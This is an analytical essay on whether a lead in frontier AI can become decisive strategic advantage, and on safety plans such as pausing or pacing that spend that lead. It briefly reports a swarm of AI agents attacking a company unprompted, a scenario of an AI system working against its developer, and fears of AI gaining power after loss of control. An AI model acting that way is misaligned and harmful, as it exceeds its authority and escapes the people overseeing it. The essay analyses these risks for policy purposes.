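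Public scores suggest that some of Anthropic's rise was catching up. In November 2025 Epoch AI scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9, about four points below Gemini 3 Pro, then the leading model. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 160, so Anthropic had gained about ten points while the best public score had risen by only six. This comparison is rough because the scores come from different editions of Epoch's index and are uncertain by a few points. Some catching up would fit METR's suspicion that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. Public leads among the top American companies have stayed within a few months.

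Anthropic's revenue shows a similar pattern. It has grown about tenfold a year while OpenAI's has grown three- to fourfold, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Anthropic started from a much smaller base, so much of that growth was catching up. If it kept growing faster after overtaking OpenAI, it could buy more computing power and might gain a technical lead.

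Another cause of acceleration, the shift to reasoning models, applies to the whole industry. Epoch AI found strong evidence in three of four measures that progress had sped up since 2023. The best explanation was that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models. METR's earlier period, from March 2024 to October 2025, includes both reasoning and non-reasoning models from Anthropic. The faster progress since then may therefore be partly due to a shift that Anthropic's competitors had already made.

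Unreleased models could hide a lead. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and had not released it by early November, so it may have been using the model for research for three months or more. If research ran at twice its old pace, three months would bring as much progress as six months did before. But competitors also hold models back, so public scores understate Anthropic's lead only if it holds its models back for longer than they do. If Anthropic waited four months before each release and a rival waited one, public scores would understate its lead by three months.

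The redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks it knows something useful that its rivals do not. Kokotajlo's argument for a growing lead depends on this kind of unshared knowledge. But a company in a close race would also keep its methods private, so the redactions do not show how large the advantage is.

Evidence from at least one other leading developer could settle much of this. Evaluators would need:

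- scores for its unreleased models on the same private tests, with the date on which each training run ended;
- results on long, poorly defined research tasks as well as on benchmarks;
- the computing power it spends on experiments, and a measure of how much AI speeds up its researchers that does not rely on their own estimates.

They would also need to collect these data more than once. If Anthropic were separating from the rest, a rival would take longer to match each new internal Anthropic model than the one before. If AI were speeding up every leading developer, the rival's scores would also start to climb faster, perhaps a few months after Anthropic's. The delay would then stay about the same even as the gap in points grew.

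## Whether a technical lead turns into strategic advantage

The last premise of the argument for a decisive lead is that having better models than anyone else gives a developer power over others. Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" requires complete world domination, which is hard to test for. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a more practical standard, under which an actor must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance. The actor must also plausibly be willing to do this, so a weapon it would never use does not meet the standard.

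Using a model to gain a strategic advantage takes time, and rivals keep improving meanwhile. The lead therefore has to outlast the weapons programme, hacking campaign or industrial expansion it is meant to support.

### Weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works because a country that suffers a nuclear attack can still strike back hard enough to make the attack a mistake. An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it removes that threat. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes several ways to do so:

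- The attacker kills the opposing leaders, so that nobody can order retaliation.
- The attacker destroys the opponent's missiles, bombers and submarines before they can fire.
- The attacker survives the retaliation with shelters or missile defences.

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI might help an attacker disarm a nuclear-armed opponent by finding hidden warheads and submarines, or by directing drone swarms against command posts. But the attack would have to be nearly perfect. If the opponent had 200 warheads and the attacker destroyed 95% of them, the remaining ten would be enough to devastate several cities. The attacker also couldn't rehearse against the real target.

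Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years might be enough for a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, put more weight on how suddenly the advantage arrives. They argue that if AI improved military power gradually, other states would build their own systems and stay roughly level, so only a very rapid leap would give one state a decisive advantage.

A technical lead in AI would be difficult to turn quickly into strategic advantage. Chan and colleagues point out that even superhuman AI might have to wait for experiments, supplies of specialised materials and regulators. An army would then have to fit any new weapon into its existing forces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength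 depends mainly on having many important weapons such as drones, and robotics has progressed too slowly for them to be built very rapidly. None of these writers gives a firm estimate of how long deployment would take, but building weapons in large numbers would presumably take years unless AI transformed manufacturing first.

The early Cold War shows that even years of superiority may not turn into strategic advantage. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, but until about the mid-1950s only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior American officers wanted a preventive war. President Eisenhower rejected the idea because of the expected death toll, saying there weren't "enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". The episode is weak evidence about a weapon that could disarm an opponent without mass killing, since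 that would remove Eisenhower's main objection.

### Cyber operations

Hacking needs no new factories, so it might turn a short lead into power faster than other weapons could. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of a field where a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

States have seldom achieved broad and lasting effects with cyberattacks. According to CNAS (2025), cyberattacks played a fairly modest role when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, partly because sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work. Many experts had expected a sweeping cyber offensive. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, attributes states' limited success to the difficulty of predicting what an operation will do, restrictive secrecy rules, and a shortage of experts. He expects AI agents to help mainly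 by easing the shortage.

If AI systems cut the preparation for an operation from months to days, a lead of a few months could leave time for many operations. But a state planning to disable an enemy's nuclear command would need great confidence in the result, which extra experts would only partly provide. The state would also have to keep the systems disabled while the victim tried to repair them. Defenders could use AI too, and Chan and colleagues think attack and defence might keep pace in purely digital fields. A short lead would therefore matter most against an opponent that was slow to fix its weaknesses.

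### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the clearest account of how this might work, though it describes its conclusions as speculative.

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same rate, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. But if AI and robots could do all work, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output. Its growth rate might then rise as its economy grew. Forethought uses this equation:

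*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

*Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is the same constant for every country. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output, the others have 40%, and the two sides neither trade with nor copy each other. By the time the leader has 99%, its output has grown almost 200-fold, while the others' has tripled. Forethought estimates that factories and machines would take a year to double soon after human-level AI. If the leader's output first doubled in that time, it would reach 99% in just under two years (calculated from the equation).

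To outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it, the leader must start with more than half of world output. The United States has about 25%, so if it refused to trade, the other countries could form a bloc with 75% and outgrow it. To reach 60%, American output would have to grow 4.5-fold relative to everyone else's, which would take about 26 months if the American economy doubled every year and no other economy grew. Even on these generous assumptions, the whole process would take about four years, and most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth this much. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they could start sooner.

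Forethought considers the spread of technology the strongest objection. Other countries can buy a robot and take it apart, or train their models on an American model's answers. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a lot by helping foreign factories build robots. If they helped German factories, for example, the new robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block very profitable sales, and Forethought thinks it might do so only to exclude authoritarian rivals, or if a small group had seized power.

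A commenter on the LessWrong post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected leaks to matter less once AI systems did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets. The commenter thought even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a sizeable head start in the intelligence explosion ("Years definitely, months maybe") and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The economic route therefore takes the longest and depends on rivals staying peaceful throughout.

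If it succeeded, the country could make its position permanent by claiming energy and materials in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so the first country to harvest much of the rest could stay ahead even after others copied its technology.

### One company in control of an industry

A company could try something similar by dominating frontier AI and then buying or building most of the world's productive equipment. Forethought imagines a company that is the first to automate its research, uses its better models to attract investment, buys most of the AI chips and lobbies against competition law. Its monopoly would last only until another company automated its own research and obtained a similar number of chips.

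The world's productive equipment is worth about $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion of it and doubled its holdings every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought estimates one doubling a year, at which rate the company would need more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. Forethought called it unlikely but plausible that one company would outgrow the rest of the world this way, and later judged it more likely because equipment might double much faster after an explosion in AI software.

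ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, has had no competitor at the top of its field for years, yet governments decide whether it may sell to China. Controlling an essential industry has given it large profits but little political power. An AI company could argue that shutting it down would wreck the economy, and it could use its AI to persuade or hack officials, which ASML cannot do with its machines. But officials would also have strong national security reasons to step in early.

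### Theft, sabotage and early strikes

Rival governments would have the same reasons to act, and some could steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which level five means resisting the top-priority operations of the most capable states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and they could not reach level four or five in a few months.

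A government could also attack the leader's data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman argue that nuclear powers such as China and Russia would see an American project that endangered their deterrent as a threat to their survival. They might risk a limited cyber or conventional attack, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. They would have to attack before the project succeeded.

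Katzke and Futerman think the leader could avoid this danger if its rivals don't understand how important the technology is, if the project stays secret, or if the rivals think they can win the race themselves. Secrecy is unlikely for a project of that size. The recent record looks most like a race that both sides think they can win, since a country seven months behind has a good reason to keep building. That reason weakens as the gap widens, so a decisive lead would also be the most likely to provoke an attack.

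In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this danger as a deterrent. Under their scheme, called mutual assured AI malfunction, any state that tried to build superintelligence alone would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time but doubt it would last. Destroying a data centre does not destroy better algorithms, and a future project might not need one large site. If the leader's digital defences became very strong, rivals could sabotage its project only with missiles. A government might also fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed a secret project was there.

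### Fifteen levels ahead, or one

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how large a technical lead must be to become decisive. They imagine ranking AI systems by capability level. People who want to race to AGI often seem to assume that, at some level, being one level ahead of competitors gives a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the leader may need to be at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15. A small lead would then bring ordinary advantages, like those of a slightly better air force.

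The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how many levels a real advantage would take. The argument works best if progress stays steady. If automated research made progress much faster, a follower four months behind could go from one level behind to fifteen.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that an intelligence explosion would also make it harder for people to control the systems, and a country that lost control of its AI would have no advantage to use. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that the risk of losing control is highest during the very rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage. This is a strong objection to racing for national advantage. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a lead can bring power, because Bostrom feared that the AI system itself would end up with that power.

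Doubts about whether a technical lead would bring dominance weaken the case for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first score the outcomes as supporters of racing see them. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races, so racing is always the better choice. They then lower the score for a two-sided race to 1 because of its dangers, and the score for racing alone to 3 because the benefit of winning is doubtful. With these scores, a country gains nothing by racing unless it expects its rival to race. Only the order of the scores matters, and anyone confident that the leader will dominate would keep the score for racing alone at 4.

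### The hacking lead of spring 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that it was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished it too. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) covered AISI's first result for GPT-5.5, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives figures from May.

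| Reported | Model | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview also finished a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

GPT-5.5's first result came 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic may have had the ability for about two months by then, since its staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, but OpenAI had presumably been testing its own model privately too. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models with confidence. Two models with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by at least three successes out of ten about a quarter of the time, so the gap between six and three could be chance.

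If Anthropic had used its model to gain control over others, or had clearly been able to, that would have supported the premise that a lead brings power. The simulations give no evidence of either. They had no active defenders and did not penalize the models for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

The premise did not fail either, because nobody tried to use the lead to gain strategic advantage. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI companies and others. Axios reported that the head start this was supposed to give defenders was disappearing faster than expected. The lead was also only weeks long and in one skill, far smaller than the leads Aschenbrenner and Forethought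 had in mind. The evidence would count heavily against their view only if a company or state held a large lead, tried to turn it into power and failed.

The episode does show how little time a company may have before a competitor gains a similar ability. Countries may have longer. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China either already has models with comparable hacking abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. CNAS estimates that human experts take months to plan a sophisticated attack, so the longer estimate would give an American agency enough time to plan one even at that pace. AISI's simulations did not test whether such an attack could permanently disable a nuclear-armed country's defences.

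## Safety plans that depend on having a lead to spend

A lead of a few months may be too short to give a developer power over anyone, but it could still give the developer time for safety work. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and finds that its newest model behaves dangerously. It could stop improving the model for four months, work on the problem and still be two months ahead. Several plans for building advanced AI safely depend on someone having such a lead and being willing to use it this way.

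### How a close rival makes the leader careless

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

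score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

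If all the teams know each other's capabilities, only the top two matter. Call the gap between them Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ. If it let the leader win, it could expect *s* × (1 − *e*). The leader can take precautions up to the point where these two payoffs are equal, which gives

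*s* = Δ / *e*

When enmity, *e*, is 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5 and runs a 50% risk of disaster, while a leader that is 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk. If enmity fell to 0.5, the leader that is 0.5 ahead could choose complete safety, but the one that is 0.1 ahead would still run an 80% risk.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the expected gap between the top two of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), which shrinks as *n* grows. The table shows the chance of disaster when *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

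| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race became more dangerous when teams knew more. Adding teams usually raised the risk too, but reduced it when teams knew only their own capability and capability mattered much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. At *μ* = 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

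The teams in this model choose once, and the first AI ends the race. The model measures the gap between teams in capability, so nobody can convert it into months. It also assumes that coming second is very bad. If a technical lead brings only ordinary commercial advantages, teams have less reason to fear a rival's success, and a leader with the same margin can be more cautious.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that if developers share their algorithms and code, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will reach the final stage close together. He imagined that making a system safe takes six months of work that can begin only once the rest of the system is finished. In a close race, a team that did this work might lose the lead to a less careful one. The more teams near the frontier, the more likely at least one will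 go ahead without safeguards. The same problem arises if safety makes a system less useful, for example if the safe version runs a hundred times slower.

Bostrom still favored publishing safety techniques, and he accepted that openness makes it harder for a small group to take control of the future. But he doubted that many equally strong AI systems would keep each other in check, because systems built from shared code might have the same flaw. The leading American companies have published much less since he wrote, but they are still only weeks or months apart, so secrecy alone has not given any of them six months to spare.

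### Who would slow down, and for how long

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 contains an early promise of this kind, though it commits a follower, rather than the leader, to act. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, OpenAI's move would remove the runner-up and so widen the leader's margin. That helps much less if a third company is only weeks behind. OpenAI would also have to agree that a competitor was both close to success and careful enough to deserve help.

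Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to keep a "healthy" lead over China. In Situational Awareness, he wrote that the leader might have to "cash in" part of its lead, perhaps by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or by moving much of its computing power to safety research. He thought a two-year lead would allow this and a two-month lead would leave no margin. He expected arms control to fail because each side would be too tempted to break out of an agreement and race ahead.

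*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the leading company, OpenBrain, slows down after finding evidence that its best system is working against it. It shuts the system down and builds new ones whose reasoning people can read. China is only about two months behind at that point, so the American government makes the other leading American companies give OpenBrain most of their chips, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The safe ending depends on the government enlarging OpenBrain's lead before the company uses it to slow down.

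Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted safety plans in 2025 by how much political will each requires. In his Plan A, a strong international agreement ends most of the racing and allows a slowdown of perhaps ten years. In Plan B, the American government treats the lead as a top security priority, which might provide one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months with little government help. In Plan D, the company does not spend its lead, so a small number of worried employees do what they can with limited resources.

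Anthropic had promised in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Bostrom's reasoning can be used to defend this, since a developer that pauses in a close race may only hand the lead to someone less careful. But the promise no longer applies in a close race, which is when Armstrong and colleagues expect developers to take the greatest risks.

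Seven months later Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for this because AI systems had begun to speed up AI research and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In a passage that Qian quotes, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. He therefore also wanted tighter chip controls and stronger measures against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express'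 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### Months of lead against months of safety work

The plans ask for different amounts of time, and the record of recent years fits only the smaller ones.

| Plan | Time for safety work | Who has to be behind | Typical gap since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's Plan C | 2 to 9 months | Less careful companies | Weeks to about 3 months |
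| Aschenbrenner | About 6 months | China | About 7 months |
| Greenblatt's Plan B | 1 to 3 years | China | About 7 months |
| Amodei | 1 to 2 years | China | About 7 months |

Amodei's figures conflict with his goal. In a second essay, published on 30 November 2026, he wrote that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a report hostile to the essay. If the lead over China limits how long democracies can slow down, a 12-month lead would allow the shortest slowdown in his range, and a six-month lead would allow half of that. Any further slowdown would require a wider lead or China's agreement.

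A company also has trouble knowing how far ahead it is, because it can test its own unreleased models but not its rivals'. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, nearly matched Mythos Preview in the British government's hacking tests only 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A company that planned a four-month pause based on public scores could find that a rival had been level with it from the start.

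The Mythos episode is also the closest thing to a test of how much of its lead a developer loses by holding back a model. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company benefits if the public thinks its caution set it back, but the timing of GPT-5.5 supports it.

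In November, Amodei announced a further delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Small-scale research continued. Rivals did not slow down. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, though it had presumably planned them before it knew of any delay.

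Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The post concedes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The objection matters because competitors are unlikely to match a pause they cannot check.

If the leader pauses, how quickly a rival would catch up depends on where the rival's progress comes from. A rival that does all its own research gains a month for every month the leader is paused, but one that learns from the leader has less to learn as it gets closer. In Gan's model, a rival that learns from the leader takes longer than its original lag to catch up with a paused leader, unless it has as much computing power as the leader.

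### When followers slow down with the leader

In December 2026 ChinaTalk published an argument that slowing down would hurt the United States less than most people think. It compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader, a comparison Bostrom had made for lagging projects in general. If the leader slows down, Chinese developers have fewer new methods and model outputs to copy.

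In the article's example, following closely is worth six months to Chinese developers. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. They would stay about as far behind the best released American models as they are now, but fall further behind the unreleased ones.

The example can be extended to other delays using ChinaTalk's rounded figures, which put Chinese developers seven months behind now and 13 months behind if they had to work alone. The calculation assumes that copying keeps them seven months behind the best public model, and that they are never more than 13 months behind the best American model, released or not.

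| Extra delay before release (months) | Lag behind released American models (months) | Lag behind unreleased ones (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 |
| 12 | 1 | 13 |

On these assumptions, a delay of up to six months does not narrow the public gap. After that, Chinese developers gain more from their own work than from copying, and each extra month of delay narrows the gap by a month.

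The argument depends on the six-month figure, which comes mainly from the rough estimate of what distillation is worth. If copying is worth only two months, American companies can delay releases by only two months before the gap starts to close. Similarly, if defences against distillation work as well as Anthropic claims, Chinese developers are already losing much of what they gained from copying, and a release delay would take little more from them. A delay also wouldn't stop spies from stealing unreleased models, or researchers who change jobs from taking their knowledge of unreleased work with them.

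The argument also applies only to followers that copy. OpenAI did not need Mythos Preview's outputs to build GPT-5.5, so an American company that holds back its models alone loses ground to the others. ChinaTalk also acknowledges that holding models back is not the same as pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability. The company can keep improving its model in private and using it for research, which is the activity that worried Amodei. Longer testing would make customers safer, but the company's own staff would still be working with untested systems.

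Real pacing would limit the inputs to AI development, such as computing power or the use of AI in research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a chunk of its lead this way, but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes several times more computing power. By the Institute for Progress's figures, a sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, so American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose only about three and a quarter months of it.

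Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion from a smaller American advantage in computing power, nine to one. He argues that this advantage will matter more as AI improves, because more chips will then mean more AI researchers and more AI workers across the economy. He considers several objections, including that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not, and that export controls might fail. By the Institute for Progress's conversion, nine to one gives a lead of about ten months, and halving American computing power would leave about seven. Copying would shorten the lead further, leaving little room for error in any of these figures.

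These calculations hold only while China is short of chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 "a critical year" for whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. He says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its chips. If an American slowdown lasted several years, planners would need to update their estimates along the way.

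### How large a lead would be enough

Qian, a researcher at GovAI, doubts that any of these calculations will lead to a slowdown. People in Washington told her that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wrote that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" to leave room for pacing.

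Qian argues that people judge the lead by how threatened they feel, and that benchmarks do little to reassure them. When American models are clearly ahead, people point to China's electricity, engineers or data instead. She considers these worries mostly ill-informed. Almost two-thirds of China's electricity use is industrial, for example, and DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation.

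President Trump's position fits her description. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September he said the United States was ahead of China and concluded that it must not slow down, because "whoever wins AI wins". Psychology aside, one way to widen the lead is to push American AI forward faster, including with AI systems that do AI research, but that would use up the time the lead was supposed to provide.

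A government could keep the required lead from shifting by fixing it in advance as the months the safety work needs plus an allowance for error in measuring the lead. With Aschenbrenner's six months of work and an error of three months, the required lead would be nine months. According to ChinaTalk, the United States may already be about nine months ahead if unreleased models are counted. But the six months is a guess, since nobody knows how long it takes to make a much more capable system safe. A government that assumed twelve months instead could conclude from the same evidence that it had to keep racing.

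### Slowing down together

Some safety measures take so little time that no project needs a lead to carry them out. Astral Codex Ten lists typical legal demands on the largest companies, such as publishing a safety policy, testing whether a model can hack critical infrastructure and telling the government if it can. These measures cost little compared with training a model, but they would not give researchers the months that Bostrom or Amodei had in mind.

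For longer delays, Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams, building trust between them, and making agreements that hold every team to more safety than it would choose in a race. Such an agreement slows all the teams by the same amount, so their order stays the same whatever the leader's margin.

Amodei's plan moves in this direction in three steps. First, each company gives independent evaluators such as METR the kind of access its own employees have, so that outsiders can check its promises. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Infobae's Spanish-language report *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that the American government would have to exempt them from competition law to allow this. The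 third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed with Amodei about the need to pace frontier AI development.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know more about each other take more risks, so the evaluators could increase the danger by publishing how far each company had got. A runner-up would then learn exactly when to cut corners. But the model leaves out enforceable agreements, which need someone to check them. Evaluators could confirm that a company had kept its promises without publishing its latest scores.

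In his second essay, Amodei proposed a law that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. A regulator could extend the wait. He compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with exceptions for safety and security research. If a company finished a new model every six months and used each one for research at once, a 60- to 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to eight or nine months at most, since the company could keep working with its older model. The rule would matter more in an intelligence explosion, where each generation would otherwise arrive sooner than the one before, because the wait would set a minimum time between generations.

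According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure, and that rules written for companies with many lawyers would protect those companies from newcomers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi instead criticises Amodei on safety grounds. He thinks the safety practices Anthropic wants others to copy are still badly inadequate, so setting an example doesn't justify racing to the frontier.

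An American law would remove the need for one American company to lead the others, but only an agreement that included China would remove the country's need to lead China. Amodei suggests a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the SALT treaties of the 1970s, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. He considers it just at the edge of what is possible. Those two countries could count each other's missile silos by satellite, but satellites can't detect whether a company is using its newest model to design the next one, so each country would have to let inspectors into its AI companies.
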